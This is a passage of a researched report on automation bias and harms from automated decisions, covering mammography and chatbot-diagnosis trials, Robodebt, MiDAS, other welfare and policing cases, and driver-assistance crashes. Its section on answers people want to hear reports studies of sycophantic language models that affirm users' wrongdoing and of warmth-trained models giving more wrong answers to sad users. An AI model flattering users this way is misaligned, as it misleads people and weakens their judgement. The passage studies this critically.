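In a pilot study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience in Britain's national breast screening programme, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

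The final set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers found a median of 71 per cent of those cancers without the AI and 39 per cent with it.

By contrast, on 14 normal mammograms where the AI had marked something suspicious, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. But using the AI also made them miss more of the cancers that it had missed. That is a bad exchange, since a false alarm usually causes a woman some worry and a second test, while a missed cancer may do her much more harm.

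Automation bias may not be the whole explanation. The AI round always came second, and if readers had become more reluctant to mark anything by then, that alone would explain both changes. On the cancers that the AI missed, eye tracking recorded 0.44 fixations a second with the AI and 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6 per cent seems too small to account for so many missed tumours. Perhaps the readers saw much the same things as before but judged them harmless because the AI had not marked them.

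Chen's team recommends that suppliers tune their products to miss fewer cancers, because humans may dismiss the false alarms, but that they do so without showing more prompts. Cases with four or more prompts took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. As with Omnilert's gun detector, the two aims conflict unless the detector improves.

### Doctors who consult a chatbot

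When an AI marks an image, the reader can inspect the marked spot, but checking a language model's written advice may mean working through the whole case again. People defer more to an output the harder it is to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. *Augmentation or erosion* also raises the concern that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the advice deserves, but found no direct test of this in the studies it covered.

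Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians marked the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

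Doctors with altered advice scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for those with unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The gap in the accuracy of doctors' first-choice diagnoses was 18.3 points.

These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation lowered scores. If they cover all six cases and the wrong advice lowered scores only on the three altered ones, the drop on those three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70 per cent of each group looked at the advice.

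The comparison group, however, received good AI advice rather than none. The trial therefore shows the gap between good and bad recommendations, not how doctors would have scored without a chatbot. It does establish that doctors still made errors by following bad advice, even though they were free to ignore it and had learned why they might need to.

### Answers that people want to hear

Unlike the doctors, who had no personal reason to prefer a wrong diagnosis, someone asking for advice about a quarrel has a preferred answer, and a sycophantic model is likely to give it.

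*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models endorse what users say they have done or plan to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than humans. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of cases.

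The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a model set to be either sycophantic or not. Participants in all three then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

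When people imagined being in a conflict, a sycophantic reply raised their belief that they were in the right by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. It also reduced their willingness to make amends by 1.45 and 1.03 points. The effects were smaller in the live conversations, where belief rose by 1.04 points and willingness fell by 0.49. These figures are the better guide to ordinary use, because people knew the history of their own quarrels and had a stake in them, and they are still large for one short chat. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement.

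Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use those models again. This makes sycophancy unusually hard for users to catch. A person who notices that a chatbot has named the wrong pope will trust it less, but praise for bad behaviour made participants trust the models more. They often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

These results are hard to read as a measure of error for two reasons. First, nobody can look up who was right in a quarrel, so the standard is the majority view on an American internet forum, though Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other human judges. Second, the experiments compared endorsing replies only with critical ones, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite than they would otherwise have been. The researchers considered adding a neutral condition but found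 that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the reply from warm and human to flat and mechanical, and it made no significant difference to how people judged their own behaviour. However, tone does seem to affect how often the model is wrong. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then trained each of five models on them. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, but the figures that follow are from the 2025 preprint.

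The warmer models gave more wrong answers to questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points, less than the 10 to 30 points given in the preprint's abstract. It reached 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Two of the models also went through the same training with cold, direct replies, and they did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth caused the extra errors, not retraining in general.

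Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not users, so the study cannot show how many of the extra wrong answers people would have believed. The rise in wrong answers when messages expressed sadness is still worrying, since distressed people may struggle to check what they read.

### What reduces over-reliance

The evidence that teaching people about automation bias helps is mixed. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training focused on the bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Chen's mammogram readers showed a similar split. With the AI, they correctly cleared more of the images it falsely flagged than they had alone, though still fewer than half, but they found far fewer of the cancers it missed. Qazi's doctors still showed a large effect after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so we cannot tell whether the training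 reduced the effect.

A second person may help less than expected. Skitka and colleagues also compared two-person crews with people working alone, and the crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. The reviewers at Kenwood High School did cancel the false alert, but they could see a photograph, whereas two people relying on the same display have no independent evidence to offer each other.

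*AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), reports that Dratsch has recommended making users feel accountable for their own decisions, showing them the probability of each output and teaching them how the system reasons. An organisation can assign responsibility much more easily than it can make people feel it. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on airline-style "glass cockpit" pilots in an experiment, it had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had imposed accountability on them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and those pilots may be more careful people in general.

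The same pilots tended to misremember their decisions, recalling expected warning signs that had not been there. Investigators who ask people after an accident why they trusted a machine may therefore get inaccurate answers.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation gives people something to check, but a persuasive rationale can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

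Telling people that advice comes from an AI does not seem to protect them either. Cheng and colleagues gave participants identical replies and told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Those who were told it was an AI trusted the source less and rated the advice lower, but the advice influenced them just as much.

The most encouraging result comes from a trial that told physicians how uncertain the AI's advice was. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72 physicians trained in using AI were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, based on the average verdict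 of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That interval is consistent with anything from a trivial benefit to a very large one, and the design cannot separate the effects of the two cues. The traffic light may also work less well on natural errors, which models often share. The experimenters had inserted the errors in this study, so three independent models had a good chance of spotting them. In the broadcasters' 2025 audit, three of the four assistants named a dead pope as the current one, and a panel of similar models might well have given that answer a green light.

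A different remedy, aimed at anchoring, is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. When Chen's readers worked alone, they found 71 per cent of the cancers that the AI missed, so notes from a first unaided look would have included most of them. The readers might still have crossed some out after seeing the AI's result. Recording a judgement first also takes time, and people often buy the tool to save time.

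### The cost of ignoring good advice

Any of these measures could go too far, because patients also suffer when a doctor distrusts a tool that is usually right. Suppose a tool gives correct advice in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor who always follows it is right 90 times. A more sceptical doctor corrects five of the tool's ten errors but wrongly overrules it in five cases where it was right, so she is also right 90 times.

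Doctors sometimes leave good AI advice unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored higher than the physicians who could use it.

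*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* warns against blaming the result on physicians' overconfidence, because the model-only comparison was exploratory and the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause. Physicians may also have asked poor questions or failed to recognise the useful part of a long answer. The same review describes another trial in which GPT-4 improved 92 physicians' decisions about how to manage patients by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. Whether people benefit from a model therefore seems to depend on the task as well as on their attitude to the model.

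People are sometimes more sceptical of a machine's opinion than of a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined what happens when a second reader reviews a first opinion on a mammogram. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI as if it came from a human. The second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (80.8 per cent) than with a human (85.0 per cent), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose.

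These second readers were doing a familiar job, checking someone else's opinion. Dratsch's radiologists were rating images themselves, with an AI suggestion beside them. This difference might explain why the second readers resisted wrong AI opinions while Dratsch's radiologists mostly accepted them, though the studies also differed in many other ways.

### From test cases to patients

The AI advice in these experiments is wrong far more often than most people would tolerate in a product. In Dratsch's experiment, 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the eye-tracking study the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. In Qazi's first trial, half of the recommendations were wrong for the doctors who got altered advice, and in the second, half were wrong for everyone. Researchers include this many errors so that they have enough to count. If the AI made one error in a thousand cases,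 a radiologist would have to read cases for weeks to come across a few.

It is hard to say which way this distorts the results. Frequent errors give participants a chance to become suspicious, so people may rely even more on a tool that has been right for months. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention also suggests this, since participants had something to judge on every screen, unlike someone on an uneventful night shift. But nobody's health depended on the written cases, so participants may have checked less than they would for a patient. They also didn't face the risks that patients take when they follow a chatbot's medical advice. Clinicians at work can also order another test, ask a colleague or wait to see how the patient does.

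*Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of errors in real care. Automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, had wrongly diagnosed some patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots. If both figures are shares of all the wrong readings, clinicians caught three-quarters of the errors, a much better rate than Dratsch's most experienced radiologists managed, but one in ten patients with a wrong reading was still treated for a condition they did not have.

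## Inquiries into automated decisions by public bodies and police

People investigating a real case have to trace the wrong output back from the person it harmed, whereas experimenters know which outputs are wrong because they planted the errors. The welfare office or police force that acted on the output holds most of the evidence, though courts, auditors and commissions of inquiry can sometimes force its release. They have reconstructed several cases in which wrong outputs led to debts, fraud accusations, lost care, cancelled visas or arrests. Most of the welfare systems involved were rule-based, but one part of a Dutch benefits system used machine learning, as do voice matching and face recognition.

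### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a rule-based program called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The program decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefit and whether people who had already received it had committed fraud (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed some of these cases and found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings it reviewed were wrong (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

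At least two faults contributed. A glitch in importing data meant that the $47 million system often accused people without having all the information it needed. The Detroit Free Press pieced this together from records obtained under freedom-of-information law, in a story republished as Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. People who sued the companies behind the software in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* said that it spread an employer's reported quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, so someone who lost a job halfway through the quarter appeared to have been earning while claiming. They said it then sent these people a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked, and treated failure to respond as a sign of fraud.

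Michigan's MiDAS system ran for almost two years without active human oversight and falsely accused at least 20,000 people of fraud. Some faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, because state law then set the penalty for fraud at up to four times the disputed benefit. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. In autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the findings. In April 2016 the state's Auditor General was still telling the agency to explain its accusations to the people it accused.

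In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported a lower error rate in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which described a review of about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. Of the cases it had reviewed that year, the agency confirmed 52.5 per cent and reversed 47.5 per cent, which means nearly half the people in that batch should not have had a fraud finding against them. The 93 per cent comes from an earlier batch, so neither figure describes the system's work as a whole, and in both reviews the state was checking its own decisions. Michigan refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action, nine years after the first accusations.

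### How Robodebt made a debt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had declared with the annual totals their employers gave the tax office. Glenn (2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the national government, reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that this comparison found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and that staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained unexplained, required the employer to supply exact pay details.

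Robodebt, a rule-based scheme that began in 2015, dropped most of this work. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out what replaced it, fortnight by fortnight:

1. Take the person's annual pay from tax office records.
2. Divide it evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. Subtract the earnings that the person declared for the fortnight in question.
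4. Invite the person to show that the difference does not mean undeclared pay.
5. If the person fails to show this, demand repayment of the benefit that the supposed extra pay would have ruled out.

In practice, step 2 used whatever period of employment the employer had named, which was often the whole year.

A hypothetical worker, single and without children, earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the year and then loses her job. She spends the second half on Newstart, the unemployment payment of the time, and truthfully declares no earnings. YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* (2017) gives the full payment as A$538.80 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254 and by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

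| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$20,800 ÷ 26 = A$800 |
| Cut for earnings between A$104 and A$254 | A$0 | 150 × 0.50 = A$75 |
| Cut for earnings above A$254 | A$0 | 546 × 0.60 = A$327.60 |
| Correct payment | A$538.80 | A$136.20 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$402.60 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,233.80 |

With the 10 per cent penalty the scheme could add, she owes A$5,757.18, although she declared everything correctly and received exactly what the law allowed. This example uses one set of rates all year and ignores credits that let some people keep more of their benefit. Deanna Amato, the student whose court case eventually ended the scheme, was in much the same position. She had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment for the other six.

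Averaging could also err in the recipient's favour. Someone who earned A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should have lost A$48 of benefit, but their average of A$100 is below the threshold, so they would lose nothing. Glenn noted that some people did better this way. The department told him it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, so it could not say which error was more common.

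It could at least have found out how rarely the assumption of even pay was true. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed the department's data for the later royal commission and summarised the results in The Conversation article *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among people with earnings, about 5 per cent of those on Newstart and less than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year. More than 80 per cent of the rest had periods when their income was over A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

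### Why so few people could correct it

The invitation to explain was the only check left, and the department made it hard to use. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, listed the obstacles in its overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to push people online. Many letters went to addresses people had left years before. The department asked about pay from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

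Only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have predicted that most people would get a debt by default. By 27 January 2017, debts had been calculated by averaging for 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those the online system had dealt with.

People who replied could fare as badly as those who did not. Glenn describes Mr S, a casual security guard who had claimed benefit only when he had no work. The website asked him to confirm his annual pay, and he did, because the figure was right. The system then averaged it. He had no payslips, his employer had gone out of business, and he said Centrelink, the department's benefits service, would not accept bank statements instead. Ms H had left a job in November, but her employer's record covered the full year. A compliance officer reviewing her case wrongly decided that she had worked there throughout,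 and a debt collector wrote to her soon afterwards.

| Complainant | Debt at first | After reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ms H | A$5,874.53 | A$0 |
| Mr S | A$3,777.43 | A$0 |
| Ms G | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 |
| Ms D | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 |
| Ms B | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 |

Together these five debts fell from A$16,211 to A$1,210. Glenn picked these complaints as case studies, so we can't use them to estimate how much too high the average debt was. They do show how much the outcome depended on getting a person to look at payslips. Ms D had her payslips and a diary of her hours all along, but could not find out how to enter them.

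### Four years to stop it

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme started. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that Cabinet approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal.

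By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The Ombudsman investigated, and the anti-corruption investigators later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled him. They cleared four other people whom the royal commission had referred to them. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". By that standard, Mr S's debt was accurate until he supplied better information. Ministers nevertheless cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

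Several members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals disagreed and set averaged debts aside. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department corrected those individual debts but continued the scheme. In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted an opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised. When a woman named Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it to nil, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said that September that averaged income could not prove a debt without other evidence. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019, more than four years after the first ones, and the court made a declaration consistent with the Solicitor-General's advice in Amato's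 case.

Robodebt is a borderline case of an everyday error. Miscalculating an irregular income by averaging it is an ordinary mistake. But from early 2017 the departments had ample evidence that the mistake was common and probably unlawful, and they kept collecting the debts. So the debts of 2015 and 2016 fit the definition better than the later ones.

The harm went beyond money. Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, was twice chased for more than A$14,000. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) names two men, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, who died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. The timing alone does not prove that the notices caused their deaths. Under the settlement, causation is assessed case by case, and relatives can claim for their own psychiatric illness if the debt "materially contributed" to the death.

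The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. News reports put the number affected at about 450,000, which presumably includes people who had never paid. An initial class action settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page by Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the applicants proposed A$403.55 million for claims, A$71.25 million for the company that had funded the litigation and A$200,000 for the lead applicants. Under that proposal, the roughly 125,000 registered claimants would get an average of about A$3,200 each. Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment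 must wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. The government has admitted no liability.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance under an exceptionally harsh repayment rule. From 2013, it also used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory.

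A high risk score only sent a file to an official, who might find a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The tax authority then often demanded back the entire year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros, and treated some of the parents as fraudsters. It had been doing this long before the model existed, so the model can explain only part of the harm, and it probably affected which parents were harmed more than how badly.

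The courts did not check whether the punishment fitted the mistake, and the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee held officials, ministers, parliament and the courts all partly responsible in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned a month later. Early estimates were that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 parents between 2005 and 2019. The state has since recognised well over that number as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. Families had already lost homes and savings, and child protection services had taken more than a thousand of their children into care, though people disagree about how many of those removals resulted from the debts.

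### Home care in Arkansas and English tests in Britain

In 2016 Arkansas began using a rule-based algorithm to decide, from answers to a health questionnaire, how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, would receive. Many people lost hours although their condition had not changed since the year before. Hoffmann reports that mistakes in how the software handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy gave wrong results for more than 19 per cent of beneficiaries. Beneficiaries complained, but they could not see that the program had mishandled their diagnoses, and neither the agency nor the vendor found the mistakes until a lawsuit made them inspect the code. A state judge barred the algorithm in May 2018, more than two years after its introduction, because the agency had not given proper public notice of the change.

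The British case involved machine learning. The testing company ETS ran an English exam that many immigrants took to keep their visas, and it used voice recognition to look for impostors who had sat the exam for several candidates. The software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings. ETS called a flagged result invalid only if two members of staff agreed. Staff classified more than half of the flagged results as invalid and the rest as questionable, and the government cancelled thousands of visas and began deporting people.

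A filter that flags nearly everything gives the listeners who check its results almost no information, and Hoffmann thinks automation bias and anchoring led them to trust it anyway. That would fit the experiments on radiologists, though nobody has tested these listeners. But BBC reporters filmed real cheating at test centres in 2014, and British ministers have relied on this ever since to defend the cancellations. In 2022 an immigration tribunal ruled that the government's evidence was strong enough to require an answer from anyone accused. The number of innocent people who lost visas is therefore still in dispute, and there is no general compensation scheme for them.

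### From a candidate match to an arrest

When police use face recognition, they start with a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a shop's camera. The software compares it with a database of driving-licence photos or mugshots and returns the closest faces as candidates. It will usually return some even if the suspect isn't in the database, in which case all of them are wrong. A search through millions of faces is quite likely to find a stranger who looks very like the suspect. If police then show the stranger's photo to a witness, the witness may well identify the stranger as the suspect. That identification isn't independent evidence, even though the resemblance is real, because the same resemblance put the stranger in the line-up.

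In October 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A Michigan State Police analyst ran a facial recognition search on a still from the shop's video, and it returned an old licence photo of Robert Williams. The document sent to Detroit police warned that the match was only an investigative lead, not probable cause for arrest. Detroit officers put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen the thief only on the same video. She picked Williams. In January 2020, police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. They had not asked where he was on the day of the theft. As at Kenwood High School, officers acted on the output without the caution that had originally come with it.

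Williams's was the first such arrest to become widely known, in June 2020, but Nijeer Parks had been jailed earlier. He spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in early 2019 over a theft he did not commit, and the press did not report his case until December 2020.

Police have failed to check different kinds of evidence before arresting people. In February 2023, Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking and held her for about 11 hours. Nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. In July 2025, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. A Fargo detective had compared her licence photo and social media pictures with surveillance images and thought that her face, build and hair matched. She spent more than five months in jail. Bank records, which police could have requested before the arrest, showed that she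 had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Her case, which became public in March 2026, was considerably worse than Williams's six years earlier.

The Washington Post had identified eight people wrongfully arrested in this way in the United States by January 2025, and found that police had failed to check alibis in most of those cases. Hoffmann counted at least eleven incidents in the AI Incident Database by October 2025, but one incident can cover several people, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Both are minimums, because a defendant may never learn that a search started the investigation, and a plea bargain leaves no acquittal to count. Nobody publishes the number of searches, so no one can calculate how often one leads to a wrongful arrest.

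Police and vendors have mostly defended the technology and faulted the investigations. Clearview AI, a large supplier, tells police to treat its results as leads that they must verify. Detroit's police chief blamed Woodruff's arrest on poor investigative work. In 2024, Detroit paid Williams US$300,000 and agreed that its officers may not arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows a match, without independent evidence. The line-up restriction matters most because a photo line-up had made the match against Williams look confirmed.

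### Model, staff or policy

People who study these cases disagree about what went wrong. Hoffmann classifies the Arkansas errors and the wrongful arrests as AI failures, but the English tests as a failure of human oversight. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, said in the university's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* that "it is not the machine that failed", and blamed human judgement about what the machine could do. A third view is that the fault lay in a policy that made citizens disprove a debt or an accusation.

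For Robodebt, the evidence for the third view is strong, because the department used the same tax data in three different ways in quick succession. Before 2015, staff checked each case before raising a debt. From July 2015, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies and raised debts from the tax data when people did not reply. The automated system came a year later. Unconfirmed debts therefore began with the policy change, while staff were still doing the work, and software then multiplied them. The department had once investigated 20,000 cases a year, and by late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week.

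The software itself sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Fixing these faults would not have stopped the averaging.

The department argued that the data matching had not changed and that it was reasonable to ask people about discrepancies. About 20 per cent of the people it contacted gave an explanation and turned out to owe nothing, a similar share to that under the old procedure. Glenn agreed that critics were wrong to call this an error rate, which is fair because asking people about a discrepancy is not a decision that they owe money. But the other 80 per cent includes everyone who never answered, whether or not they owed anything, so the figure does not show how many debts were wrong.

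Shifting the burden of proof to the person assessed leaves more errors uncorrected. If silence counts as agreement and 60 per cent of people stay silent, as in the 2015 pilots, roughly 60 per cent of errors go through unchallenged. MiDAS shifted the burden in the same way. A more accurate program would have reduced errors in both schemes, but requiring staff to confirm a person's pay before raising a debt would have done more.

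In Arkansas, the program was more to blame, since correct code would have given many people their hours back. Blame for the arrests is harder to assign. A better algorithm would return fewer wrong candidates, but the law already required police to have grounds for an arrest. The simplest explanation is that officers stopped investigating once they had a name, which puts most of the fault with them and with departments that had no rule against it.

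### What inquiries can and cannot find

An inquiry's findings depend on its power to obtain evidence. The royal commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. Without those documents, it would have been hard to discover that officials had received legal warnings in 2014. The Ombudsman had investigated the same scheme six years earlier, with the department's cooperation, and was satisfied with what it found. The lawyers who settled the first class action in 2020 also lacked the commission's evidence, which is why claimants later got a second settlement more than four times as large.

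The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct but did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions compelled by its investigators were not admissible in a criminal trial.

Inquiries also depend on people complaining. Between November 2016 and January 2017, the Ombudsman received 241 complaints about the automated debts. By the end of that period, there were 99,404 averaged debts, about 400 for every complaint. Robodebt was large enough that even one complaint per 400 debts caused a scandal. At that rate, a system that wrongly charged 2,000 people might produce five complaints, and an agency could settle all five by correcting the debts, as Human Services tried to do with Masterton.

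This matters for any attempt to say which errors did harm first. The dates below are only for systems that somebody challenged.

| System | Type | First known harm | Official finding or admission of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Rule-based | Late 2013 | 2016 |
| Dutch risk model | Machine learning, with staff deciding | 2013 or later | 2020 |
| English-test voice matching | Machine learning | 2014 | Still disputed |
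| Robodebt | Rule-based | 2015 | 2019 |
| Arkansas home care | Rule-based | 2016 | By 2018 |
| Face recognition arrests | Machine learning | 2019 | 2020 |

Governments had used computers to calculate benefits for decades before 2013, and at least one of those programs probably charged people money they didn't owe.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a permanent body the power to audit such systems. Such a body could test a system before anyone complained. A quick comparison of a sample of payslips with Robodebt's averaged figures would have exposed the problem during the 2015 pilots.

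## Mandatory reports on driver assistance and medical devices

In the United States, companies that make cars or medical devices must report certain harms to a regulator even if nobody has complained, whereas ombudsmen and courts usually look at a system only after a complaint. These reports have led to large investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance systems and raised questions about AI in operating theatres. But companies can report only the harms they hear about, and they don't have to say how often people used the product without harm.

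The duty to report driver-assistance crashes began in 2021. By then, investigators had reconstructed two early deaths in detail, one in a customer's car and one involving a test vehicle.

### The 2016 and 2018 deaths

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving his Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver is supposed to supervise it. A truck turned left across the road in front of him. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer at 74 miles per hour, killing him.

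The software did not recognise the trailer as an obstacle. Tesla had designed the automatic braking mainly to avoid hitting the back of another vehicle, not one crossing the car's path. Tesla said the trailer's white side was hard to see against a bright sky. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, reconstructed the crash and concluded that the trailer should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds, or about 230 metres at his speed.

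The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip. The car had detected Brown's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. According to Automotive Fleet, the truck driver told a reporter that Brown had been playing a Harry Potter film, but the NTSB did not confirm this.

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without a recall, but said this did not mean it had found the car free of defects. The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too heavily on the automation. It also criticised Tesla's design for letting him stop paying attention for so long.

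In the second case, the software detected the victim but did not work out what she was. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed her. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data:

- 5.6 seconds before impact: the radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle.
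- From 5.2 seconds: the classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change the software discards her earlier positions, so it cannot tell that she is steadily crossing the road.
- 1.2 seconds: the software recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back from braking for one second.
- 0.2 seconds: it begins to slow the car and sounds an alert.
- 0.02 seconds: the human operator takes the wheel.

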